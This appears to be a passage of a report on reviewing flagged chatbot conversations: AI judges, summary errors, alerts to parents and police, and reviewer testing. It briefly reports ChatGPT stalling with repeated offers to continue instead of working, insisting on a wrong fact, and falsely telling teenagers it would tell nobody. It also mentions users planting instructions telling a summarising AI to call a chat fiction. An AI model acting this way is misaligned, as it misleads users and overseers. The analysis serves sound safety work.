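OpenAI has used AI models to find faults in ChatGPT's behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how these "AI judges" search past conversations, only from users whose settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

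The judge then explains what went wrong, quotes the conversation as evidence and rates the severity from 0 to 7. In one case, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT named a different earthquake and, when the user objected, insisted that there had been no recent earthquake there. An engineer could check the judge's explanation from a few quotations without knowing anything else about the user.

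When a fault is a pattern, the evidence has to include several turns. In another chat, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to continue, instead of doing the work. A single quotation would have looked harmless.

GPT-5's severity ratings were closer to those of human experts than were the ratings from two older models, o3 and o1. Sheahan doesn't report how often the quotations supported the models' explanations. A company would need that figure before letting reviewers rely on the explanations.

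In May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries, which are short notes about worrying things a user said earlier. ChatGPT can use them in rare, high-risk situations, including in a later conversation. OpenAI describes them as context for the model and doesn't mention giving them to human reviewers. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality.

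OpenAI doesn't publish the spread of scores or explain what a 4 means. If the scale starts at 1, an average of 4.34 could mean that most notes contain a small slip, or that about one in six is completely wrong and the rest are perfect. When ChatGPT relies on a false note, it will probably reply too cautiously. But if a reviewer relied on a note that a user owned a gun, when the user had said that his uncle owned one, the mistake could cause a needless police visit. High relevance makes a false note more dangerous, because a reviewer would ignore one about something trivial.

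### What helps a person check an AI's verdict

A company could show the reviewer a bare label such as "threat", an explanation of the label, or quotations from the chat. Google DeepMind compared similar options in its work on amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), paid online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already researched each sentence, and different groups of raters saw different parts of its work.

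The most relevant results come from 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure, since a company would send its doubtful cases to people. Raters with no help were right 69.3 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent for those who saw the fact-checker's search results and the passages it had quoted. No other combination significantly improved overall accuracy, including those that added the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence.

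Seeing the AI's quotations, reasoning and verdict helped raters on sentences the AI had judged correctly, where they reached 86 per cent accuracy. On sentences it had misjudged, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. Quotations without the reasoning or verdict helped less when the AI was right, but did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

Once practice had made the raters more skilled, the quotations no longer made them more accurate, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help. Experienced safety reviewers might also gain little accuracy from quotations. However, the raters could always search the web, while a reviewer who receives a summary without the transcript has no other evidence.

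*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 232 people judged whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. Everyone saw both the text and an earlier verdict from one group of human raters. Participants were right 49.8 per cent of the time with no further help, 48.2 per cent when they also saw an AI's prediction, and 60.9 per cent when a model instead named features of the conversation that the earlier verdict had probably overlooked.

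Features chosen by another program, which ignored the earlier verdict, didn't help (48.0 per cent). Pointing to specific parts of the text seems to help only if it adds to what the reader already has. The study counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of a larger group of raters, so it measured agreement with other people, not whether anyone was in danger.

An explanation can also discourage people from looking at the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people could open two source documents in the same window as the AI's verdict. Of those who received no real explanation, 83 per cent opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who received one. People given an explanation were no more likely to accept the AI's wrong verdicts, perhaps because nearly everyone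 still read some of the evidence.

Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10 to 28 per cent of people followed links to outside sources. Quotations should therefore appear on the reviewer's screen, next to the claims they support.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people on hard questions after showing them an AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, barely above the 37.7 per cent that the AI achieved alone. People mostly adopted the AI's good suggestions but rarely caught its bad ones. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but the gain was not statistically significant when it was wrong.

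In the same study, a method that split each question into smaller parts helped with several tasks but not with detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was being deceptive. A chat summary organised by topic could fail in the same way, by listing a user's remarks about guns without showing whether the user was angry or joking.

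These experiments support showing the reviewer quotations first and holding back the AI's verdict until the reviewer has formed a view, though none of them asked people to judge danger from a summary alone.

### Errors in medical summaries

Hospitals have published more careful measurements of these errors than chatbot companies have. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from tests of AI-written notes. The invention rate was 1.47 per cent and the omission rate was 3.45 per cent. The researchers judged 44 per cent of the inventions serious enough to affect a patient's care.

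Those rates are per sentence, so a longer summary is more likely to contain an error. If errors were independent and 1.47 per cent of sentences contained an invention, a five-sentence summary would have about a 7 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a 20-sentence summary about a 26 per cent chance.

Spoken conversations are a closer match to chats. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* examined AI summaries of 31 phone calls about people having heart attacks. Raters found more omissions than false statements, though they often praised the summaries for leaving out unimportant talk. Several times, when a doctor said a drug was being considered or was ready to give, the AI wrote that the patient had received it. Two summaries put events in the wrong order.

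A summary could mislead a safety reviewer in the same ways. It could change "I thought about buying a knife" to "the user bought a knife". If it puts an apology before the threat it was meant to withdraw, the threat seems to still stand.

The AI may also invent a motive. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated patient records, one AI summary correctly said that a doctor had increased a diabetes drug, but wrongly said it was because the patient's condition was getting worse. The patient had tolerated the lower dose, and the doctor was moving to the next one. A similar mistake could be disastrous in a summary of why someone asked about a poison.

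People make mistakes in summaries too. Clinicians in that study noted 11 errors in the AI summaries and 12 in those written by other clinicians, so a company that distrusts AI summaries should be just as careful with a colleague's handover note. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* looked at summaries of 100 emergency visits written by two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and found that the average error had little potential for harm.

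### How a summary can mislead a reviewer

A summary may repeat the error that raised the flag. If the summarising model is told that the classifier detected a threat, it may look for one and describe whatever comes closest. The reviewer then seems to have two independent signs of danger, but the second partly depends on the first. Withholding the classifier's score from the summarising model would help, but two similar models may still misread the same sentence in the same way.

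Anthropic found that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing went wrong. Anthropic recommends giving the model an explicit way to answer "nothing notable". For the same reason, a safety company should ask "Does the user threaten anyone?" instead of "What threat does the user make?"

Summaries can easily lose irony and disclaimers. Tamkin and colleagues list sarcasm and slang among the things Clio may misread. In a related example from Sheahan, a user asked ChatGPT to rewrite messages begging someone for money, and the AI judge treated the distress in those messages as a sign that the user might be distressed. The judge had come across a possible scam, partly by luck. A reviewer who read only "user in distress" might have offered the user help without noticing the possible scam.

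Summaries can also sound more certain or harsher than the original text. Anthropic says Clio's cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions for writing them favour describing harm clearly. Ordinary legal guidance can become "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats can become "overconfidence". A summary might similarly turn "I could kill him" into "the user expresses homicidal intent".

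Some users will try to manipulate the summary. A person planning an attack could include a passage telling any AI that reads the chat to describe it as fiction. Sumers and colleagues keep their exact instructions to the model secret to make such manipulation harder.

Verbatim quotations with turn numbers reduce several of these risks. A simple program can confirm that each quotation appears in the turn the summary cites, which rules out invented quotations. The program can't check whether the model chose them fairly, so the company should ask for the strongest passages on both sides. The model should quote whole sentences, because quoting only part of a sentence can mislead even when the words are exact.

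Quotations can't prove that something is absent. To check a summary's claim that the user never mentions a weapon, the reviewer has to rely on a search or open the transcript under the staged-access rules. A summary without quotations may give the reviewer too little to meet the legal requirement for meaningful involvement.

### A birthday cake in two summaries

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for an almond cake recipe for her mother-in-law's birthday. In turn 3 she writes, "She's told the whole family I can't bake. I'm this close to poisoning her." The AI asks whether she means it, and in turn 5 she replies, "God, no. She's a nightmare, but she's our nightmare."

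In turn 7 she writes, "Gran's recipe wants a handful of bitter almonds. Aren't those toxic? How many is too many?" The AI explains that bitter almonds can release cyanide and suggests ordinary almonds with a little extract. She ends the chat in turn 9 with "Extract it is. I'd like all twelve of us to make it to the coffee."

The software flags the chat, and a model that knows the reason for the flag writes this summary:

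> The user intends to poison her mother-in-law at a family party. She asks how much of a toxic ingredient would be dangerous. The AI does not give an amount.

A reviewer would see a target, a means and an occasion, and might well start a police referral. The first sentence is false, but it is more convincing because the second is nearly accurate and the third is true.

Now suppose the model makes the same mistake but has to support each claim with quotations and include the best evidence against it.

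| Claim in the summary | Quotation | What the reviewer can notice |
|---|---|---|
| She intends to poison her mother-in-law | Turn 3: "She's told the whole family I can't bake. I'm this close to poisoning her." | This is a common exaggeration, and the summary calls it a plan |
| She asks how much would be dangerous | Turn 7: "Gran's recipe wants a handful of bitter almonds. Aren't those toxic? How many is too many?" | She seems to be checking whether an old recipe is safe |
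| Evidence against | Turn 5: "God, no. She's a nightmare, but she's our nightmare." Turn 9: "Extract it is. I'd like all twelve of us to make it to the coffee." | She denies meaning it and gives up the bitter almonds |

The summary is still wrong, but the reviewer can now see the error. If the model had quoted only "I'm this close to poisoning her" and "How many is too many?", both quotations would have passed the automatic check and made the false claim look stronger.

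Someone planning a poisoning might also write "God, no". If the denial seems doubtful, the reviewer can open the AI's replies. The reviewer would have good reason to worry if the woman had ignored the suggestion to use extract and asked for the amount again.

Since the chat has only nine turns, it would be simpler to show the reviewer all of it. The second summary would be much more useful if those nine turns came in the middle of 300 turns about the woman's marriage, because the reviewer could dismiss the flag after reading four quotations.

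## Tell other people only what they need to act

A reviewer who doubts a summary can open the chat and check it. A parent, nurse or police officer who hears from the company usually can't, so they may never learn a detail the company leaves out. But the company also can't take back a detail it has shared, for example if an alert tells a father that his daughter has a girlfriend.

### How hospitals hand over patients

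Hospital staff also have to choose what to tell a colleague when they hand over a patient. Many use SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse might tell a doctor that Mr Shah's blood pressure has dropped (situation), that he had bowel surgery yesterday (background), that he may be bleeding (assessment), and that the doctor should come now (recommendation). A version called ISBAR starts with an introduction, which a police dispatcher would also need if an AI company rang about a stranger.

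SBAR is popular, but the evidence for it is modest. Lazzari and Rabottini (2025), in *The use of Introduction, Situation, Background, Assessment, and Recommendation handover*, reviewed 29 studies of ISBAR because its effects were still uncertain. SBAR's four headings may also be too few. *Standardisation Strategies for Nursing Handovers in Paediatric Hospitalisation*, a 2026 review, describes a simulation that compared SBAR with a set of cards covering 11 categories. Staff who used the cards passed on more information in the same time.

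I-PASS has better evidence behind it. According to Harvard Medical School, its five parts are illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, situational awareness and contingency planning (what might go wrong and what to do about it), and a synthesis, in which the person taking over repeats the main points back.

Starmer, Landrigan and colleagues tested the I-PASS handoff program in nine children's hospitals (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). They measured errors for six months, spent six months training junior doctors to use I-PASS, and then measured errors for another six months. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable injuries fell by 30 per cent, while unpreventable injuries hardly changed, which suggests the patients hadn't simply become easier to treat.

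The trial had no control group of hospitals, so other improvements over the same period may explain part of the fall. The doctors also received training, observation and a publicity campaign, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the format from the rest. Boston Children's Hospital's *I-PASS this patient to you* reports that adverse events fell by almost half in a later study of 32 hospitals of different kinds. That result is less certain because it relied on clinicians' reports.

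The doctors could open the patient's record both before and after they started using I-PASS, so the trial didn't test whether a short message works better than a full record, or whether recipients can manage without the record. With I-PASS, the doctors included more of the important facts and took about the same time, roughly two and a half minutes per patient. The trial therefore supports choosing the important facts in advance and making sure the message includes them.

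*Intrahospital Handovers before and after the Implementation of ISBAR Communication*, a study of nurses moving patients out of intensive care, lists delayed treatment, wrong diagnoses and wrong treatment among the consequences of leaving out significant information. A parent who receives a text message is in a weaker position than those nurses, with no record to consult and often nobody to ask. A company can make up for some of this by including a phone number that reaches the reviewer and a contingency plan, such as whom to call if the teenager doesn't answer.

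### What health law lets clinicians share

American health privacy rules (HIPAA) require hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to disclose only the "minimum necessary" for the purpose. The limit doesn't apply when one clinician shares information with another for treatment, because the clinician sharing it can't always predict what the other will need. HIPAA generally doesn't bind the company behind a consumer chatbot, but the distinction is useful there too. The company has more reason to give background to a nurse who will treat the user than to a police officer who will visit the user's home.

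HIPAA also allows a clinician to disclose information without the patient's consent if they believe in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat. The recipient must be someone reasonably able to help, who may be the person under threat. Knowing or caring about the user isn't enough, so a cousin on another continent would be a poor recipient.

Sometimes a therapist has to act. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He told the campus police, who detained the student but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and the student killed her.

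In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, the therapist might warn the victim, call the police or take other steps. The court added that the therapist should disclose discreetly and preserve as much of the patient's privacy as preventing the danger allows. Other states have adopted different versions of the duty, and some permit a warning without requiring one. The duty rests on the relationship between a therapist and a patient, so it doesn't automatically extend to a chatbot company.

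The therapist in *Tarasoff* warned the police, but the warning failed, partly because they made their own judgment after a short meeting with the patient, who was calm, and partly because nobody warned the person in danger. A company that calls the police about a threat should therefore make sure they know who the possible victim is.

Health and care staff in England follow the Caldicott principles, the first six of which came from a 1997 review chaired by Fiona Caldicott. They require staff to justify each use of confidential information, use the minimum necessary and restrict access to people who need it. A second review in 2013 found that staff had become too reluctant to share information, and added a seventh principle, that the duty to share can be as important as the duty to protect confidentiality. An eighth, added in 2020, calls on organisations to tell patients how they use confidential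 information.

The seventh principle addresses how a company that cares about privacy could easily send a message so vague that the recipient does nothing, which would expose the user without helping anyone.

### When crisis lines send help

Crisis lines have dealt with this problem for longer than AI companies. The 988 Lifeline, to which ChatGPT directs users in the United States, asks its counsellors to start with the least intrusive response. The counsellor works with the caller on a plan to stay safe, which might mean the caller handing their tablets to a friend or agreeing to a visit. Counsellors send emergency services without the caller's agreement only if they believe the caller is at imminent risk and can't or won't take steps to stay safe. The Lifeline says fewer than 2 per cent of calls involve emergency services.

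Among callers already at imminent risk, the proportion is much higher. Gould and colleagues (2016) examined reports on 491 such calls at eight American crisis centres. Counsellors got the caller to cooperate in about three-quarters of the calls and sent help without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter.

The Lifeline doesn't receive a caller's exact location, so counsellors who send help often have only a phone number to give the dispatcher, who can use it to find the caller. Responders also need to know what the caller plans to do or has already done, and whether there is a weapon, but they seldom need to know why the caller is in despair.

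Unwanted visits can do harm. By the Washington Post's count, about one in five people whom American police shoot dead has a known mental illness. The risk of any one visit is far lower, but this is still a reason to tell officers that the person they are visiting is ill and has threatened nobody. The harm can also come later. Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 who had been in a psychiatric hospital against their will. Most described losing trust, and some had since hidden suicidal feelings from professionals. The sample was small, and people with strong feelings about their treatment may have been more willing to take part. Trans Lifeline, a crisis line for transgender people, doesn't send emergency services without the caller's consent.

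Companies already make such referrals on a large scale. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) reports more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in a year over Facebook and Instagram posts that suggested a credible risk of suicide. Meta gives no figures for what the responders found, which would help show how many visits were needed. It is now building a way to alert emergency services about conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI.

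### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

In August 2025 OpenAI was considering a feature that would let users agree in advance to have someone contacted in a crisis. It launched the feature in May 2026 and described it in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects signs of serious suicide risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact first. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case, which OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message.

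According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the message to a trusted contact gives the user's name and says that they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern. It asks the contact to get in touch with the user, warns that the system can be wrong, and explains when to call emergency services. The contact doesn't see any of the chat.

OpenAI also promises that nobody will review the chat for this purpose unless the user receives a warning. This unusual protection gives the user a chance to explain, or to call the friend before OpenAI does. It may also lead some people to stop typing when they most need to talk to someone.

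A user choosing a contact already knows whether a relative is safe to tell, whereas a reviewer would have to guess from the chat. However, the people at greatest risk may not have set up a contact. Chatterjee (2026), in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, notes that setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis. A user with nobody to name can't use the feature at all.

The contact has to do much of the assessment. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises them to find a private moment, ask directly about suicide, and find out whether the user might act today or soon. If they can't reach the user, it suggests trying another route or asking someone else to check. Relying on the contact is sensible when they can reach the user, because a friend can learn more from a five-minute call than from a few alarming lines of chat. It works less well if the contact reads the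 message at midnight and the user's phone is off.

### What parents receive

OpenAI applies the same limit to its alerts to parents who have linked their accounts with their teenager's. Either can end the link, but the parent is told if the teenager does. *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, from OpenAI, lists three reasons for an alert: a serious self-harm concern, signs of disordered eating that could affect the teenager's health, and the closure of the teenager's account over violent conversations. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reported the account-closure alerts in July. The parent receives a brief description of the type of concern and links to support, but no part of the conversation. OpenAI's support staff can't provide a transcript later.

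Meta's alerts are similar, but parents can see more background. Before an alert goes out, a person checks every Meta AI chat that the software flags, and Meta alerts the parent if the teenager's intent is unclear. The alerts are available to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta plans to extend them worldwide by the end of 2026. Supervising parents can also see the topics their teenager raised with Meta AI in the past seven days, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. They see up to ten topics but none of the messages, and the teenager sees the same list.

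Instagram sends parents a separate alert when their teenager repeatedly searches for terms about suicide or self-harm. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) describes a full-screen message that explains this pattern. Parents who read it learn what their child did, which they would not learn from a message that only names a type of concern. But a few searches are weaker evidence than a conversation that a person has read.

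Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, sends parents an activity report instead of a crisis alert. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) described it at launch as a weekly email. According to the company's wording, as recorded by ConductAtlas, the teenager has to set up the report, which covers the time they spent and the characters they used most. Futurism found that the company promised teenagers their chats would stay private. A parent could read that their son spent two hours a day with one character without learning that he had talked about dying. Australia's eSafety Commissioner notes that Character.AI has barred under-18s from open-ended chats since 25 November 2025, so the reports now cover less risky activities.

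| Alert or report | What the recipient learns | Does a person review it first? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Contact | The user's name, and that suicide came up in a worrying way | Yes |
| OpenAI, parents | The type of concern, and any account closure | Yes for self-harm and eating; the process for closures may differ |
| Meta AI, parents | That a chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm | Yes |
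| Instagram searches, parents | That the teenager repeatedly searched for such terms | Meta describes only an automatic threshold |
| Character.AI, parents | Time spent and most-used characters | No, it is a routine report |

### Alerts that never arrive

An alert's wording matters only if the company sends the alert. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American watchdog Common Sense Media, published its tests of ChatGPT's mode for teenagers in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents and wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The institute reported that none of the parents received an alert.

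Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the test prompts warranted a crisis resource. A prompt may call for a helpline number without justifying a message to a parent, and one alert could cover several prompts from the same account, so the difference doesn't mean that 249 alerts were missing. But no further alert followed either of the two as the worrying conversations went on, and a parent might have taken the silence to mean that things had improved.

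According to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), OpenAI objected that links between accounts can take several hours to activate and that the testers hadn't waited long enough. The institute replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the institute suspected that alerts depend more on a user's history than on what the user has just written. If so, OpenAI may be using context to avoid false alarms, which would make it more likely to miss a teenager who asks for help for the first time.

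Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that ChatGPT assured testers it wouldn't tell anybody about their conversations. A teenager who believed this and was then confronted by a parent who had received an alert would have good reason to feel tricked. The AI should describe the company's rules accurately, even if some users then say less.

### Should the alert include what the teenager wrote?

The case for leaving out the teenager's own words is strongest when the parent is part of the problem, like a violent father or the homophobic parents in the diary that school software flagged. Even a loving parent may fixate on one cruel sentence about themselves and argue instead of listening. Teenagers who expect their parents to see what they write may also stop writing it.

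Parents have to decide how fast to act. "Your child may need support" could mean a talk at the weekend or leaving work immediately. Parents also wouldn't know from a general alert that there are tablets in a school bag, though removing them may be the most useful thing they can do that night.

There appears to be no public study of how recipients respond to these alerts, whether they act sooner when an alert contains more information, or how the users feel afterwards. Meta worries that sending too many alerts would make them less useful. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says a false alarm is better than silence. Neither company has published figures to support its view.

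Marking some alerts as urgent might spare parents unnecessary journeys but lead others to wait during an emergency. Suppose a company sends 100 alerts, and in ten of them the teenager is in danger that night. If every alert looks the same, parents who always rush home make 90 unnecessary journeys, and parents who wait until the evening arrive late for all ten emergencies. Now suppose reviewers mark an alert "tonight" in eight of the ten emergencies and, by mistake, in 18 of the other 90 cases. If parents rush home only for marked alerts, they make 18 unnecessary journeys, but the parents of two teenagers in danger wait because they think an unmarked alert means they can.

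The company can reduce that risk by never sending an alert that sounds relaxed. In ordinary cases it could ask the parent to speak to the teenager today, and in urgent cases to go to the teenager now, without revealing why the reviewer is worried.

Some advice protects the user without revealing what they said. If every suicide alert asks parents to lock away medicines and guns, parents can't tell from that advice whether their teenager mentioned either. The company needs to add a private detail only if the general advice wouldn't be enough, for example if there are tablets somewhere the parent wouldn't look.

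### What to put in a police referral

OpenAI has said that it will give emergency responders only the information they need to protect a teenager, but neither it nor Meta has published an example of a referral. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act partly limits what companies can share. In an emergency that involves a danger of death or serious injury, it lets an online service voluntarily give the authorities messages that relate to the emergency. It isn't settled how far the act covers chatbot companies. If the police want more, they can usually ask a court, as they did in the case of the father who photographed his son for a doctor.

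A referral about a threat to someone else should contain the exact words of the threat. Officers have to decide whether it is serious, and a paraphrase such as "intends to attack" may make a bad joke look like a plan. They also need the best evidence that the threat isn't serious, such as a later message withdrawing it. After the threat against Anthropic's chief executive, officers had to judge the user's explanation without seeing what he had written. This kept the rest of his chat private, but two or three turns might have shown whether he was dangerous.

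The referral should also separate what the user wrote from what the company has checked. "He wrote that he owns a rifle" and "he owns a rifle" could lead to very different visits. If the company is unsure who was using the account, it should say so, in case someone else wrote the threat to get police sent to the user's home (swatting).

When someone threatens only themselves, responders need to find the person and know what they may have taken, but rarely need the person's exact words.

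### Three messages about one girl

Suppose Nia, who is 16, has an 80-turn chat on a Thursday evening. At 9.46 p.m. she writes that she will take her grandmother's tablets, which are in her school bag, once the family is asleep. Earlier in the chat she wrote that she had failed an exam that week, had stopped taking her antidepressant two weeks earlier, and had cut herself last year without telling anyone. She also mentioned a girlfriend her family doesn't know about.

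The reviewer reads 30 turns and searches the rest for weapons, violence at home and any sign that her mother would be unsafe to tell. The search finds none. At 9.58 the company sends this to her mother, whose account is linked to Nia's:

> Nia may be at risk of suicide tonight. Please go to her now and stay with her. There may be tablets in her school bag. Take them away and lock up all the medicines in the house. Ask her calmly whether she is thinking about killing herself. If she has taken anything, or you can't find her, call 911. For advice at any hour, call 988. One of our reviewers read part of a chat she had this evening. We may have misunderstood it. We aren't sharing the chat, but you can speak to the reviewer on this number.

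The company also works with a crisis service. (OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom users could reach through ChatGPT.) The reviewer sends the nurse on duty a message in SBAR form:

> **Situation:** Nia, 16, wrote at 9.46 p.m. that she would take tablets tonight once her family was asleep. She says they are in her school bag. The name of the tablets and her phone number are below. **Background:** She says she stopped taking her antidepressant two weeks ago. She cut herself last year and has told nobody. She failed an exam this week. **Assessment:** She has described a plan, a means and a time. She hasn't said that she has taken anything. I'm not a clinician, and I have read 30 of the 80 turns. **Recommendation:** Please ring Nia now. We alerted her mother at 9.58. As far as we know, her mother isn't aware of the self-harm.

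By 10.08 the mother hasn't answered the message or two phone calls, and the nurse can't reach Nia. The company calls the police:

> We are asking for a welfare check, not reporting a crime. Nia Ferris is 16 and lives at 12 Alder Court. At 9.46 p.m. she wrote that she would take tablets tonight. She hasn't said she has taken any. She says they are in her school bag, and we can tell the ambulance crew what they are called. We found no mention of a weapon or of hurting anyone else, but we don't know what is in the house. Her mother, Dana Ferris, isn't answering her phone. Please send medical or mental health staff if you can. Could you read the address back to me?

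| Detail | Mother | Nurse | Police | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger tonight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sets how fast each of them should act |
| Tablets in the school bag | Yes | Yes | Yes | Someone has to remove them |
| Name of the tablets | No | Yes | For the ambulance crew | Affects treatment if she has taken them; her mother can read the packet |
| Home address | No | No | Yes | Only the police need it to find her |
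| Stopped antidepressant | No | Yes | No | May affect her risk and her care |
| Self-harm last year | No | Yes | No | Helps the nurse assess her |
| Failed exam | No | Yes | No | Gives the nurse a way into the conversation |
| No mention of a weapon | No | No | Yes | May affect how officers approach the house |
| Girlfriend | No | No | No | Nobody needs it tonight, and it could cause trouble at home |

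The self-harm is the hardest detail to withhold. Many parents would want to know, and Nia's mother might watch her more closely over the following weeks if she knew. But her mother already knows enough to stay with her tonight, and the nurse can help Nia tell her the rest. If the nurse later decides that the mother needs to know to keep Nia safe, the nurse can explain it to her in a conversation.

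The nurse gets the most background for the same reason that HIPAA exempts treatment from its "minimum necessary" standard. The reviewer still leaves out the girlfriend. The relationship might matter, but the nurse can ask Nia what has been happening, and Nia can choose whether to mention it.

If Nia had written that her mother hit her, the company shouldn't have sent the first message. The company would have contacted the nurse first and called the police sooner, and the police would have needed to know why nobody had told the mother.

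At 10.14 the mother rings back. Her phone had been on silent, and she is now sitting with Nia, who hasn't taken anything. The company should tell the police straight away. The police may still send officers, but they will know they are going to see a frightened family and won't have to decide whether to break down the door.

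## Test whether reviewers see enough

Nia's reviewer had read 30 of her 80 turns when the company sent its first alert. The reviewer couldn't know whether the other 50 would have changed the decision. To find out whether a view shows enough, a company has to compare what people decide from that view with what they decide after reading everything.

### Start with cases that experts have read in full

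The company takes a set of past flags and asks at least three experts to read each conversation in full, with any relevant account details. The experts work separately and don't see the first reviewer's decision or the classifier's score. They also don't see what the user did afterwards, because warning signs look obvious to someone who knows that an attack followed. Each expert records a decision and the turns that led to it.

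Those turns are useful for checking the opening excerpt before any reviewer takes part. If the decisive ones fall outside it in a quarter of the real cases, the excerpt is too short or in the wrong place.

Experts should label the conversations without seeing existing labels. In *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026), two reviewers checked existing labels on 200 real AI conversations instead of writing their own. According to the paper, this may have anchored them to those labels. The test also needs more than one expert. *SynthAVE* (2026), an audit of product labels for online shops, relied on a single expert to settle disputes and so couldn't estimate how often that expert was wrong.

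Sometimes the experts will disagree. The reviewers in *Legal Guidance in the Wild* discussed their 14 disputed conversations until they reached a consensus, which gives a single answer but hides how uncertain it was. Keeping the split is better. If two of three experts would refer a case to the police, dismissing it should count as two-thirds of a missed case, and referring it as one-third of a false alarm. The company should also report the unanimous cases separately. If reviewers using a particular view do badly only on the split cases, the view may not be the cause, since experts who read everything couldn't agree on those cases either.

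For most flags, nobody learns the truth. A man who threatened his neighbour and got a visit from the police might never have acted even without the visit. Even an arrest may not settle the question. Rijo reports that OpenAI supported its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots with a link to a story about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt through his lawyer. The test therefore uses the experts' verdicts in place of the truth, and measures how far verdicts based on a narrower view differ from those based on a careful full reading.

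### Give the same cases to different reviewers

Suppose the test set has 800 cases, of which the experts consider 200 real and 600 harmless. The company divides them at random into four batches, each with 50 real cases, and rotates the views among four reviewers.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Excerpt | Redacted | Summary | Full |
| Reviewer B | Redacted | Summary | Full | Excerpt |
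| Reviewer C | Summary | Full | Excerpt | Redacted |
| Reviewer D | Full | Excerpt | Redacted | Summary |

Each of the four reviewers reads every case once, and each sees it under a different view. A careless reviewer lowers the scores of all four views about equally. Assigning several reviewers to each row would be better still, because four people may not be typical of the team.

The company counts missed cases and false alarms under each view, and times each decision. It also counts how many turns each reviewer saw and how many of those turns the experts marked as private, since two turns about an affair expose more about a user than ten about a parking space.

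Reviewers should say how sure they are, and may answer "I can't tell from this". Staged access depends on these answers because a reviewer who is unsure after reading the excerpt will ask for more, but one who is confidently wrong will not. If an excerpt leads reviewers to dismiss 15 of the 200 real cases with high confidence, allowing them to open more text won't correct those 15 mistakes.

### Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong

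Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Two reviewers who see only "I'm this close to poisoning her" may both call it a threat because neither has seen the denial two turns later. Companies may be tempted to use agreement in place of accuracy because agreement is easy to measure.

Agreement also looks high whenever one answer is much more common than the other. The reviewers in *Legal Guidance in the Wild* agreed 94.9 per cent of the time on whether a conversation's topic label was correct, but their kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.56. They marked the label correct in 94 per cent of judgments, and two people answering at random in that proportion would agree about 89 per cent of the time. The problem is worse in a queue where one flag in a hundred is real, because two reviewers who dismiss every flag would always agree and be right 99 per cent of the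 time, yet miss every real case.

Agreement is still worth measuring, because if reviewers who see the same excerpt often disagree, either the excerpt or the rules are ambiguous.

### How many cases the test needs

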